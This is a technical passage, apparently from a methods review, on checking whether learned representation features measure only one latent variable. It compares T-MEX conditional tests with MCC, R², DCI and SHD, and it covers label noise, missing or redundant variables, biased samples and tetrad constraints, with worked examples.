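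2. **Test every checkpoint with two different kinds of test,** such as linear PCM and KCI, and accept the feature only if neither finds an extra arrow.
3. **Run the same tests on untrained encoders** with the same architecture and several random starting points.
4. **Measure how well the feature predicts the intended variable,** and set the minimum above what the other latent variables could achieve.
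5. **Choose the final checkpoint by its loss on separate data,** without looking at its T-MEX score.

The spacing in the first step matters because the training lengths of Models A and B differ by a factor of about a thousand, and there are no published results for lengths in between. If training works, the estimated weights on the unwanted variables should shrink towards zero and stay there, even if the score remains at 2. One extra arrow at a single checkpoint means little, because even an exclusive feature will show one about 10% of the time.

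Requiring an encoder to pass both tests makes false alarms more common. Model A failed linear PCM in six datasets and KCI in two, so the combined rule would fail a good encoder in up to 16% of datasets. Running each test at a 2.5% threshold would bring the rate back down. Model B would have failed the combined rule every time, because it never passed linear PCM.

The untrained encoders are a control. If they pass too, the test can't detect the kind of mixing that a random network produces, and the trained encoder's pass is weak evidence that its feature measures only one variable. KCI would probably have failed this check, given how often it passed Model B. The untrained encoders must have the same architecture as the trained one because architecture can favour some features before any training. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), for instance, contrasts a generic network with encoders designed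 to mirror the process that generated the data, and treats the second kind as having much more built in.

Repeating the training from several starting points is useful, but agreement between the runs doesn't show that a feature measures only one variable. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* distinguishes consistency across runs from alignment with the true variables. Several short runs could all produce features dominated by Z3 because Z3 varies the most.

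In the simulation, the other latent variables explain 80% of the variance in Z1, so a feature that didn't depend directly on Z1 could still reach an R² of 0.80 in the fourth step. Model B reaches only 0.67, so it fails this check even when its KCI score is perfect. Model A passes with 0.998. Model C also passes, with 0.94, so the check can't replace the independence tests. A flexible prediction method is safer than a straight line, which would give a lower R² to a feature with a curved relationship to Z1, even if the feature determined Z1 exactly.

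The last step prevents a subtler error. Suppose five checkpoints all mix variables as Model B does, and a researcher tests each on a separate sample using PCM with random forests. Each has a 34–40% chance of scoring 0, so at least one will do so about nine times in ten. If the researcher then chooses the checkpoint with the best score, its feature will usually appear exclusive, even though none of the five is.

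## Checking the verdict against correlation and prediction scores

Few researchers report T-MEX scores. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and on nonlinear independent component analysis, a related field that tries to recover hidden sources from their mixtures. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on R² and two on a score called DCI, while none used T-MEX. Readers will therefore usually have to judge an encoder from correlation and prediction scores.

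### What each score measures

**R²** is the share of a latent variable's variance that a feature can predict:

R²(Zi, F) = Var(E[Zi | F]) / Var(Zi),

where E[Zi | F] is the best prediction of Zi from F. It tells you how well you could guess Zi if you knew F. Researchers often calculate R² from all the features together, which tells you only whether the representation contains the information somewhere.

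**MCC** starts from the correlation of every feature with every latent variable. It pairs them off one to one so that the total is as high as possible, then takes the average:

MCC = (1/N) · max over pairings π of Σi |Corr(Zi, Fπ(i))|.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can use either Pearson or rank correlation. A high MCC means that each latent variable has its own feature that correlates strongly with it.

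**DCI disentanglement** is one of three DCI scores (the others are completeness and informativeness). A model predicts each of the d latent variables from all the features, and the researcher records how much each prediction relies on each feature. For one feature, let p1, …, pd be the shares of its importance that go to each latent variable. Its score is

D = 1 − H/log d, where H = −Σj pj log pj.

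D is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one variable and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With two latent variables, a feature with 90% of its importance on one and 10% on the other scores only 0.53. The overall score averages D across features, giving more weight to more important ones.

**Structural Hamming distance (SHD)** counts the arrows you would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one causal graph into another. Researchers in this field infer the arrows between latent variables from the features, then use SHD to compare them with the true arrows. An SHD of 0 means that the inferred causal relations are correct. T-MEX also counts differences between graphs, but its arrows run from latent variables to features.

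None of these scores holds the other latent variables fixed.

### What a perfect feature should score

Suppose Z2 = a·Z1 + e, where e is noise independent of Z1, and F depends only on Z1. Then F carries no information about e, so the best prediction of Z2 from F is a times the best prediction of Z1:

E[Z2 | F] = a·E[Z1 | F].

The variance of this prediction is a²·Var(E[Z1 | F]), which equals a²·Var(Z1)·R²(Z1, F). Dividing by the variance of Z2 gives the formula in Yao and colleagues:

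R²(Z2, F) = [a²·Var(Z1) / (a²·Var(Z1) + Var(e))] · R²(Z1, F).

If F measures Z1 perfectly, the last factor is 1, and the R² for Z2 is the share of Z2's variance that Z1 explains.

In the linear simulation with Models A and C, adding up the effects along every path from Z1 gives Z2 = 3·Z1 plus noise with a variance of 3, and Z3 = 4·Z1 plus noise with a variance of 4. A perfect measurement of Z1 therefore has an R² of 9/12 = 0.75 for Z2 and 16/20 = 0.80 for Z3. Model A's published values are 0.752 and 0.800. Someone who expected a feature that measures only Z1 to score near zero on the other variables would reject Model A, even though its scores nearly match those of a perfect measurement.

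### Mixing can make a feature look cleaner

Model C adds 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 to Model A's feature, and its R² for both variables falls:

| Feature | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement of Z1 (calculated) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model A (published) | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 |
| −Z1 + 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 (calculated) | 0.941 | 0.540 | 0.662 |
| Model C (published) | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 |
| Z1 + 0.2·Z2 − 0.1·Z3 (calculated) | 0.973 | 0.856 | 0.845 |

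The published values are consistent with a Model A feature close to −Z1. Because Z2 contains 3·Z1 and Z3 contains 4·Z1, the added terms contribute 0.6·Z1 − 0.4·Z1 = 0.2·Z1. This cancels a fifth of the original feature, leaving −0.8·Z1 plus noise that Z2 and Z3 partly share. The noise makes the feature worse at predicting all three variables, but the loss is much larger for Z2 and Z3.

Rank correlations follow the same pattern. Model A's are 1.000, 0.857 and 0.886 for the three variables, and Model C's are 0.967, 0.722 and 0.802. Researchers often judge a feature by how far its score for the intended variable exceeds its next-highest score. For R², that gap is 0.20 for Model A and 0.28 for Model C, so this criterion would favor Model C's mixed feature.

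The last row of the table shows that the drop in R² depends on an arbitrary sign. Training an encoder to match two views favors neither Z1 nor −Z1. If training had produced the opposite sign, the same mixing would have raised the R² for Z2 and Z3 instead of lowering it. The conditional tests would detect both extra arrows with either sign.

A single R² measures predictability and not identifiability, as Yao and colleagues conclude, but the formula above makes R² more useful than they suggest. If a feature depends only on Z1, with or without independent noise, its R² for Z2 must be 0.75 times its R² for Z1. For Model C this predicts 0.70, but the published value is 0.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 across datasets, which shows that the feature mixes variables. Model B fails more obviously, because its values of 0.83 and 0.87 exceed what even a perfect measurement of Z1 could reach.

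The exact ratio holds only if Z2 is a linear function of Z1 plus independent noise. If the relation is curved, we know only that a feature of Z1 can't predict Z2 better than Z1 does. The check also holds only Z1 fixed, so the effects of two unwanted variables can cancel and hide one of them. It is a quick way to examine published scores, but it can't replace the conditional tests.

### How correlation inflates MCC

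Joshi and colleagues worked out how MCC behaves when a feature mixes two correlated variables. In their example, Z1 is uncorrelated with the others and has a perfect feature. Z2 and Z3 have unit variance and a correlation of ρ, and their features are

F2 = Z2 + ε·Z3 and F3 = ε·Z2 + Z3, with ε between 0 and 1.

The covariance of F2 with Z2 is 1 + ερ, and the variance of F2 is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. The correlation of each mixed feature with its own variable is therefore

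r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

and MCC = (1 + 2r)/3. With ε = 0.5, each feature contains half as much of the wrong variable as of the right one:

| Correlation of Z2 and Z3 | Correlation of each mixed feature with its variable | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.930 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.963 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The features are the same in every row, but MCC approaches 1 as the variables become more alike. It also approaches 1 as ρ approaches −1, and is lowest at ρ = −ε. In a more extreme example, F2 and F3 both equal Z2 + Z3, so the encoder has produced the same mixture twice. The encoder's MCC is still 0.98 at ρ = 0.9.

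Yao and colleagues go further, stating that MCC "would obtain the highest value 1" for features of this type with arbitrary nonzero weights, even though the features are mixtures. That is not true in general. A correlation of exactly 1 between Z2 and a·Z2 + b·Z3 requires Z3 to be a linear function of Z2. With rank correlation, Z2 would still have to determine the feature completely. MCC reaches 1 only when one variable determines the other, and in that case T-MEX can't detect the mixing either. When the variables are only correlated, MCC is too high but stays below 1.

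MCC is more reliable when the latent variables are independent and there are as many features as variables. For example, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* that their method can recover each variable separately if the variables are independent, and they check this with MCC. They use R² for a weaker guarantee that allows mixing, and both metrics suit the claims they test.

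### The "weak relations" experiment

Yao and colleagues ran a simulation with weak causal relations, in which the coefficients linking the latent variables were only 0.01 to 0.1. T-MEX detected very slight mixing, but MCC and R² were both 1.0000.

Mixing should be easier to detect with MCC when the causal variables are weakly related, because a mixed feature then correlates less with each of them. Suppose Z2 = 0.055·Z1 + e, where e is noise with unit variance, and the mixed feature is Z1 + Z2. Its correlation with Z1 is 0.73. If two other features are perfect, the MCC over all three is 0.91, well below 1.0000.

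Very small noise is a more likely explanation. Yao and colleagues do not state the noise level for this run. In a related experiment, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.02 but did not scale down Z1's noise. If the noise in the example above had a standard deviation of 0.0125, Z1 would explain 95% of Z2's variance despite the small coefficient, and MCC would be 0.99998. Tiny mixing weights could have had the same effect.

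Either way, the experiment doesn't show that weak causal relations mislead MCC.

### Stress tests with constructed features

Joshi and colleagues built features directly from known latent variables instead of training encoders, so a wrong score could only be the metric's fault. Most of their experiments used five latent variables and 1,000 samples. They wanted a metric to have four properties:

- **Correlation:** the score depends on the encoder and not on how correlated the latent variables are.
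- **Missing variables:** the score is perfect only if the encoder recovers everything that can vary independently.
- **Extra features:** the score does not change when an encoder uses more features to provide the same information.
- **Noise:** random features score close to 0.

No metric had all four:

| Metric | Correlation | Missing variables | Extra features | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
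| R² | Passes | Partly | Fails | Passes |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| T-MEX | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly |

R² does best, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when the latent variables are correlated. But they calculate it from all the features together, so it is 1 even when every feature is a different mixture of the variables, as long as the full set is enough to recover them. This R² is unaffected by correlation partly because it doesn't measure mixing, so a high value is no evidence that each feature measures only one variable.

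DCI tends to make the opposite error to MCC. When the features mixed correlated variables, MCC rose towards 1 and DCI fell to nearly 0. Joshi and colleagues call the low DCI score a false negative because the features still contained all the information. But a low score is correct if the test is for exclusivity, because a mixed feature measures more than one variable.

Their finding that DCI collapses even under "moderate" mixing is harder to judge. They measure mixing by the condition number of the matrix that produces the features, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, and they treat a condition number of 1 as no mixing. But in that case their formula multiplies two random orthogonal matrices, so every feature is generally a mixture of all the variables. A condition number slightly above 1 could therefore mean thorough mixing.

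DCI can also be too high. When Joshi and colleagues gave a linearly mixed encoder more features, its DCI score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per variable to about 0.80 with ten, although every feature was still a mixture. They also prove that DCI disentanglement approaches 1 in large samples if the encoder recovers some independent variables perfectly and drops the rest, because a variable that no feature predicts has no weight in the average. However, one of their plots conflicts with this proof, showing the score falling as variables are dropped. MCC stayed at 1 even when the encoder kept only one of ten variables.

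MCC can also penalise features that each depend on only one variable. In one construction, each variable had two such features, its sine and its cosine. Neither followed the variable closely, and MCC was about 0.85. When ten features shared the information about each variable, MCC dropped to about 0.65, while DCI stayed near 1 in both cases.

### A high MCC from pure noise

MCC uses the best matching out of many, so it can be high by chance when the sample is small. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random features when there were two samples per feature and as many features as latent variables. With ten samples per feature, it was about 0.3.

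The figure of 0.83 looks too high. With ten random features and 20 samples, the largest chance correlation with any given variable averages about 0.42, and MCC cannot exceed the average of these maxima. Even with two features and four samples, the limit is about 0.67. Joshi and colleagues' theory gives 0.48, and they attribute the gap between this and their result to the theory's approximations, but those can't explain it. They may have calculated MCC on the fifth of the data they set aside for testing other metrics. With ten features, those four samples would give about 0.84.

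The problem is real, whatever the exact figure. Joshi and colleagues recommend using more than ten samples per feature and reporting the score that random features get on the same data. A typical benchmark with 64 features and 500 labelled samples has only about eight samples per feature.

### How T-MEX did in the stress tests

The ratings for T-MEX are hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues say it measures how variables respond to interventions, but Yao and colleagues designed it for observational data. Joshi and colleagues also plot scores near 1 for perfect features, which would score 0 on the original T-MEX. They must have rescaled it, but they do not explain how. If they used the share of cells in which the claimed and result matrices agree, random features would score about 0.77 with five variables, because the claimed matrix has no arrow in 20 of its 25 cells and the tests would rarely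 find one.

Some of T-MEX's detailed results are better than its ratings. With five or more variables, it stayed near 1 for perfect features at every level of correlation. Joshi and colleagues describe it as "more robust" to extra features, although they rate it a failure on that property. T-MEX returned no score for very small samples, and they recommend a sample size of at least 500.

One limitation of T-MEX is that it can fail to detect missing variables. It has one row for each feature, so an encoder with a single exclusive feature can score 0 even if it has lost nine variables out of ten. Calculating a separate R² for each latent variable from all the features would reveal the loss.

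### Correct graphs from mixed features

A correct causal graph doesn't show that the features are exclusive either. Yao and colleagues generated 100 sets of three latent variables and let the first feature mix Z1 and Z2. LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to infer the direction of causal arrows, still recovered the correct graph, with a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 0, in 77% of cases.

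But the mixed feature given to LiNGAM in this experiment was very close to a clean measurement of Z1. The causal coefficients and mixing weights were between 1 and 10, and the noise in Z2 was scaled by at most 0.02, so Z2 was almost an exact multiple of Z1. If the unscaled noise terms had equal variance, the part of Z2 not explained by Z1 made up at most 0.03% of the mixed feature's variance.

The structural Hamming distance (SHD) can be 0 even when a feature mixes two variables. Suppose Z1 causes Z2, and both cause Z3. Let the first and third features measure Z1 and Z3 perfectly, and let the second be Z2 + 10·Z1, which is mostly Z1. The second feature is still an effect of Z1, and Z3 is still a linear function of Z1 and the second feature, plus its own noise. Unless two effects happen to cancel, the features therefore have the same graph as the latent variables, and the SHD is 0.

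### Results from a real optical system

In the light tunnel experiments of Gamella and colleagues, MCC and SHD both clearly show one method failing on real images. Its MCC fell from 0.89 on simulated images to 0.29 on real ones, and its SHD rose from 2.0 to 7.6. The five latent variables form only ten pairs, so most of the graph learned from real images was wrong. Five training runs from different random starting points also produced very different graphs.

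The result on simulated images, an MCC of 0.89, is less certain. If Z2 and Z3 are uncorrelated and each feature contains half as much of the wrong variable as of the right one, the matched correlation is also 0.89. The latent variables in the tunnel experiment were correlated, which can push MCC higher, so the features could still be considerably mixed.

For the method that compares two views, Gamella and colleagues calculated R² separately for each view's encoder and averaged the results. When one view was a direct sensor reading of a polariser's angle, its encoder learned the angle almost perfectly, but the image encoder did not. The average hides this difference, because one perfect encoder and one useless one can have the same average as two mediocre ones. Gamella and colleagues also counted a high R² for the shared variables as success, since correlation kept the other variables' scores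 from being near zero. A high R² shows that the features contain the shared variables, but not that they exclude the rest.

Gamella and colleagues avoided that problem when they tested a third method, CITRIS. CITRIS learns from time series in which the researcher knows which variable was changed at each step. They evaluated it on a separate dataset in which they set all the latent variables independently, so an exclusive feature should have an R² of zero for every variable but its own. On real images, the average R² for the intended variables was only 0.09. The highest R² for an unintended variable was 0.62, which correlation between the latent variables can't explain.

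The same approach would reveal the mixing in Model C. If Z1, Z2 and Z3 were independent but kept their original variances, Model C's R² with them would be about 0.60, 0.29 and 0.12, while a perfect feature's would be 1, 0 and 0. When a simulator or instrument can make the variables independent, this is the simplest way to make R² informative about mixing. The main risk is that the encoder may behave differently on combinations that were rare in training. R² can also miss an effect that appears only in combination with another variable.

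### Comparing a feature with the true variable

Researchers who study concept bottleneck models have a similar problem. These networks first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those predictions to give an answer. If the prediction for one concept also carries information about another, researchers call this leakage. But some of that information is legitimate when the concepts themselves are correlated.

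*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced the oracle impurity score to allow for this. The score measures how well each learned concept predicts every true concept, then compares this with how well the corresponding true concept predicts them. It measures prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and combines the differences into a number from 0 to 1. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), 0 means the learned and true concepts match and 1 means they are completely misaligned.

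In the street photographs, rain predicts umbrellas with an AUC of 0.90. The perfect rain detector has the same AUC, so it has no impurity. The feature that mixes rain and umbrellas reveals exactly whether there is an umbrella, so its AUC is 1, an excess of 0.10 over rain's.

The comparison also works when mixing lowers a prediction score, as in Model C, because a score below the expected one also counts as a difference. But random noise lowers the score too, so a noisy exclusive feature can look impure. For linear relations, multiplying the expected score by the feature's own accuracy, as in the R² formula above, avoids this error.

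A companion measure, the niche impurity score, is meant to detect leakage spread over several features. For each concept, it sets aside the features most closely related to that concept (the "niche") and measures how well the remaining features predict the concept. A score of 0.5 means they do no better than chance. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both scores and argues that they avoid unrealistic assumptions about concepts being independent. However, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that the niche score tended to fall as leakage rose, and judged it unsuitable for measuring leakage. The niche score also lacks a comparison with the true concepts. If the rain detector were outside the niche for umbrellas, it would predict them with an AUC of 0.90 and appear to leak, even though it is exclusive.

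Both impurity scores can miss dependence on anything that has no label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared networks whose concept predictions relied to very different degrees on irrelevant parts of the input. All the networks scored as clean on both, because the scores only compare predictions with the labelled concepts. The differences appeared when the researchers altered the inputs and checked whether the predictions changed.

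### Which scores to report together

A useful report would include:

1. The R² of every latent variable from every feature, next to the values expected if each feature measured only its claimed variable.
2. The claimed and result matrices behind the T-MEX score, with an estimate of how strong each extra arrow is.
3. The R² of each latent variable from all the features together, to show whether any variable is missing.
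4. If MCC is included, its value for random features and for deliberately mixed copies of the true variables on the same data.

SHD is worth adding only if the researcher also claims to have recovered the causal graph.

Across the whole set of features, a high MCC with several extra arrows usually means that the features mix variables, but MCC stays high because those variables are strongly correlated. A low MCC with a high R² when predicting from all the features means that the information is present but spread across several of them. T-MEX then distinguishes features that mix variables from features that each depend on the same single variable and share the information about it, such as its sine and cosine.

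For a single feature, the R² values and the conditional tests can be read together:

| R² for the claimed variable | R² for the other variables | Conditional tests | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As expected | Only the claimed arrow | Exclusive and informative, like Model A |
| High | Above or below expected | Extra arrows | Mixed, like Model C |
| High | As expected | Extra arrows | Slight mixing, effects that cancel, or false arrows |
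| High | Above or below expected | Only the claimed arrow | The tests lacked power, or the expected values assumed the wrong relation between the variables |
| Low | As expected | Only the claimed arrow | Exclusive, but noisy or not one-to-one |
| Low | Above expected | Extra arrows, or the claimed arrow missing | Mainly measures another variable |

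## When true variables are missing, mislabelled or redundant

The conditional tests and the R² values both compare a feature with the true latent variables. A simulator provides the exact values of these variables. Without one, the researcher has to rely on labels, which may omit a variable, contain errors or include the same information twice. Any of these faults can make a good feature fail, and some can make a bad one pass.

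### A missing variable

Suppose nobody labelled rain in the street photographs, so umbrellas are the only variable on the list. The perfect rain detector is correlated with umbrellas, and there is no other variable to hold fixed, so the test produces an arrow from umbrellas to the detector. The false claim that the detector measures umbrellas would then get a perfect T-MEX score of 0.

Model A, the well-trained encoder of Yao and colleagues, would fail in the same way. Its feature measures Z1. If Z1 were missing from the list, only Z3 would look like a parent of the feature, even though Z1 directly affects all four of the other latent variables. The best prediction of Z1 from Z3 is Z3/5, and the error in this prediction is uncorrelated with Z2, Z4 and Z5. Since the variables are jointly Gaussian, Z1 is independent of those three given Z3. The partial correlation between Z1 and Z3 given the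 others is 0.45, so with 4,096 samples the tests would almost always find the arrow from Z3 to the feature, and Model A would appear to be an exclusive measurement of Z3.

This result depends on an exact cancellation that occurs because every coefficient in the simulation is 1. With coefficients chosen at random, all four variables would almost certainly appear as parents. In general, the false parents are the missing variable's own parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The last group can include variables unrelated to the missing one. For example, rain and a street-cleaning truck both make the road wet. If the road is wet and no truck has passed, it has probably rained. If wet roads and trucks are on the list but rain is not, the rain detector will seem to respond to trucks.

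The best warning sign of a missing variable is variation in the feature that the labels can't explain. Since an encoder adds no randomness, a flexible model should predict the feature almost perfectly from a complete list of variables. With Z1 missing, the other four variables would explain only about 80% of the variance in Model A's feature. This doesn't prove that an important variable is missing, because harmless camera noise also leaves unexplained variation. Looking at the cases with the largest prediction errors may show what is missing. For example, if the detector's output is unexpectedly high in photographs that all show rain, the missing label is rain.

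The same check matters when the score is 0. If a feature mixes rain with the brightness of the scene, and brightness is unlabelled and unrelated to the listed variables, the tests will treat the brightness as independent noise. A score of 0 can show only that a feature is exclusive among the listed variables.

Methods for learning causal graphs face the same problem. Ni describes FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden variables and marks any arrow ends it can't determine. The T-MEX result matrix has no such mark, so a researcher who suspects a missing variable should list the doubtful arrows separately.

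### Noisy labels

Noise in the labels is harmful, unlike independent noise in a feature. Holding a noisy label of Z1 fixed leaves part of Z1 free to vary. As Z1 varies, so will a feature that measures only Z1, along with every variable related to Z1.

The size of the resulting false dependence is easy to calculate in the linear Gaussian case. Suppose that:

- Z1 and Z2 have a correlation of ρ,
- F depends only on Z1 and independent noise, and has a correlation of f with Z1,
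- L is a label equal to Z1 plus independent error, and
- λ is the label's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from Z1.

The correlation is then fρ between F and Z2, f√λ between F and L, and ρ√λ between Z2 and L. Putting these into the standard formula for a partial correlation gives

r = fρ(1 − λ) / √((1 − f²λ)(1 − ρ²λ)).

The value of r is 0 when the label is perfect and fρ when the label is useless (λ = 0). fρ is the ordinary correlation between F and Z2, so a useless label gives the same result as leaving Z1 off the list.

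The table shows the partial correlation for ρ = 0.8, with the rough number of samples at which a test would report the false arrow 80% of the time:

| Label reliability | Noise-free feature | Feature that is half noise (f² = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.13 (450 samples) | 0.01 (45,000 samples) |
| 0.95 | 0.29 (100 samples) | 0.06 (2,000 samples) |
| 0.90 | 0.39 (50 samples) | 0.12 (570 samples) |
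| 0.80 | 0.51 (30 samples) | 0.21 (180 samples) |

A less noisy feature is more likely to fail the test, because noise obscures the false dependence. More data also makes the error more likely. With a reliability of 0.9, the half-noise feature would show the false arrow in about 22% of samples of 100 cases and 96% of samples of 1,000.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the same problem in social science. In one of their simulations, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the ratings,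 92% of the runs showed a significant but false relationship.

They also show that a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually accept, does not solve the problem. With 30,000 people and true correlations of only 0.2, the false-positive rate was 25% at that reliability and 76% at 0.4. In their calculations, the rate typically peaks at a reliability between 0.3 and 0.7. It falls at lower reliabilities because they assume the variable under test is as noisy as the control variable, so very poor measurement hides every relationship, including false ones. Adding the same assumption to the formula above closely reproduces their published error rates.

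This is a practical concern for ISTAnt, the ant-grooming dataset, because humans labelled its frames. Suppose 20% of the frames of untreated ants and 40% of the frames of treated ants show grooming, and annotators mislabel a random 5% of all frames. Even a perfect classifier would then appear to depend on the treatment. It would detect grooming in 83% of the untreated frames labelled as grooming, but in 93% of the treated frames with that label, because a larger share of "grooming" labels are wrong when grooming is rarer.

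Label errors can also hide faults. If annotators mistake some other kind of contact for grooming, a classifier trained on their labels may learn the same mistake, and it will then pass the test. Label noise can also make a feature appear to depend on a second variable. If this false dependence has the opposite sign to a real one, the two can cancel and hide the mixing.

The researcher can tell label noise from mixing by having a second person label the same cases. Averaging two independent labels, each with a reliability of 0.90, raises reliability to about 0.95, which would reduce the half-noise feature's false partial correlation from 0.12 to 0.07. But better labels would not remove an arrow caused by real mixing. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error in each variable and allow for it. These models control false positives only if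 their assumptions hold.

### Redundant variables

In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance. Suppose all three are on the list of latent variables, and the feature is a voltmeter reading. We test for an arrow from voltage to the reading by holding current and resistance fixed. If the current is 2 amperes and the resistance is 3 ohms, the voltage is always 6 volts. Voltage can't vary, so the null hypothesis is true and the test misses the real arrow.

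The other two arrows are also absent, because holding voltage fixed also fixes the feature. As long as the current is never zero, each of the three quantities is determined by the other two. With three perfect features, one for each quantity, all nine null hypotheses are therefore true. An error-free test would leave the result matrix empty and give a score of 3, the same score that three features that never change would get.

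Joshi and colleagues use a slightly larger version of this circuit, in which the ambient temperature determines the resistance. The circuit has four quantities and two physical laws, so only two of the quantities can vary freely. This number is their "effective dimensionality", defined as d − k, where d is the number of variables and k is the number of independent constraints linking them.

Real tests may still report the missing arrow, but only because their regressions are imperfect. A linear regression can't reproduce current times resistance, so it leaves some of the variation in voltage unexplained, and the feature shares that variation. Even a flexible regression can make the same small error for voltage and for a noise-free copy of it. These arrows happen to be correct, but they could disappear if the researcher used a better regression or if the feature contained noise.

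A table of correlations between the labels can miss redundancy. In Joshi and colleagues' example, Z1 = Z2·Z3, all the pairwise correlations can be zero even though two variables determine the third. A better check is to fit a flexible regression of each variable on all the others and look for an R² close to 1. But this can also miss constraints that involve several variables, as a nonlinear prediction model did in their experiments. Researchers should also look for known laws and definitions that relate the variables. For example, if dry weather, drizzle and heavy rain each have their own column of 0s and 1s, any two columns determine the third.

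The solution is to remove variables until none of those left is determined by the others. In the four-quantity circuit, we could keep current and either temperature or resistance. Removing only voltage is not enough, because temperature and resistance would still determine each other.

The choice of which variables to list affects what counts as an exclusive measurement. A voltmeter reading has one parent if the list contains voltage and resistance, but two parents, making it a mixture, if the list contains current and resistance. Both descriptions are correct. Joshi and colleagues point out that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone. The researcher therefore has to choose the list before writing the claimed matrix, and publish both.

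### Biased samples

Choosing cases by their latent values does not create false arrows, but other kinds of selection can. Suppose a rain detector wrongly reports rain in 10% of dry photographs, whether or not they show an umbrella. An archive keeps only photographs in which the detector reported rain or someone had an umbrella. Of the 500 dry photographs, it keeps:

| Dry photographs | Original number | Number kept | Kept photographs in which the detector reports rain |
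|---|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 450 | 45 | 45 (100%) |
| Umbrella | 50 | 50 | 5 (10%) |

In the archive, the detector seems to respond strongly to umbrellas even when the weather is held fixed. The selection rule created this dependence, because a dry photograph without an umbrella could enter the archive only through a false alarm.

Selecting on the feature alone would not have caused this. If the archive kept the photographs whose continuous rain score was above some threshold, the score would still be independent of umbrellas given rain. More generally, selection creates no false arrow if the probability of keeping a case is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the feature and its true parents and one that depends only on the listed latent variables. The rule "rain reported or umbrella present" can't be written this way. If the listed variables determine the feature exactly,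 any selection based on the feature and those variables is safe, because it amounts to selecting on those variables alone.

Missing labels can cause the same problem. Suppose annotators skip blurry frames more often when the ants are treated. The labelled frames of treated ants will then be sharper than those of untreated ants, so the classifier will make fewer errors on them, and its output will seem to depend on the treatment. To check for this, the researcher can compare the two groups' shares of unlabelled frames and the image quality of their labelled frames.

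Selection can also remove real arrows. If someone cleans the 1,000 street photographs by discarding the 100 "unusual" ones, which show umbrellas on dry days or rain without umbrellas, they lose all the evidence that could separate the two variables. In the remaining 900, rain and umbrellas always occur together, so each determines the other and the tests can't detect an arrow from either one.

### Testing without labels

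Psychologists faced a harder version of this problem long before neural networks, because nobody can observe intelligence directly. In 1904 Charles Spearman argued that one general factor explained why school marks in different subjects were correlated. His work led to a test, the tetrad constraint, that uses only the observed scores.

Suppose four scores X1, …, X4 depend linearly on one latent variable H, so that Xi = λi·H + εi, where λi is now the score's weight on H and the errors εi are independent of H and of one another. The covariance of any two scores is λi·λj·Var(H). If we divide the four scores into two pairs and multiply the covariances of the pairs, we always get λ1·λ2·λ3·λ4·Var(H)². All three ways of forming pairs must therefore give the same product:

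Cov(X1, X2)·Cov(X3, X4) = Cov(X1, X3)·Cov(X2, X4) = Cov(X1, X4)·Cov(X2, X3).

For a numerical check, let the weights be 1, 2, 3 and 0.5. H has unit variance, and so does a second latent variable G, which has a correlation of 0.5 with H. The three products are:

| What the scores measure | Pairs 12 and 34 | Pairs 13 and 24 | Pairs 14 and 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four measure H | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
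| X1, X2 and X3 measure H; X4 measures G | 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 |
| X1 and X2 measure H; X3 and X4 measure G | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |

*Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) gives the general patterns for a set of four scores, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the covariances of the two pairs in each split gives three products. All three are equal if at least three of the scores share a latent cause, and only two are equal if two scores share one latent cause and two share another. The constraint therefore can't distinguish four scores that share a cause from a set in which only three do, and finding which scores belong together requires comparing many sets of four.

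Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, turned such comparisons into a procedure that searches for groups of pure indicators. A pure indicator is an observed variable with a single latent parent and no other connection to the rest of the chosen model. Silva (2010), in *Measuring Latent Causal Structure*, gives an example from political science, where national product, energy use per person and the share of workers in industry all indicate how industrialised a country is.

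The method requires linear relations and at least three pure indicators for each latent variable. It also assumes that no indicator causes a latent variable and that no independence is due to an exact cancellation, such as the one in the Model A example. Even when these conditions hold, one of the reported arrows from a latent variable to an indicator may be wrong. The method also doesn't name the latent variables, so people have to interpret them using what they know about the subject.

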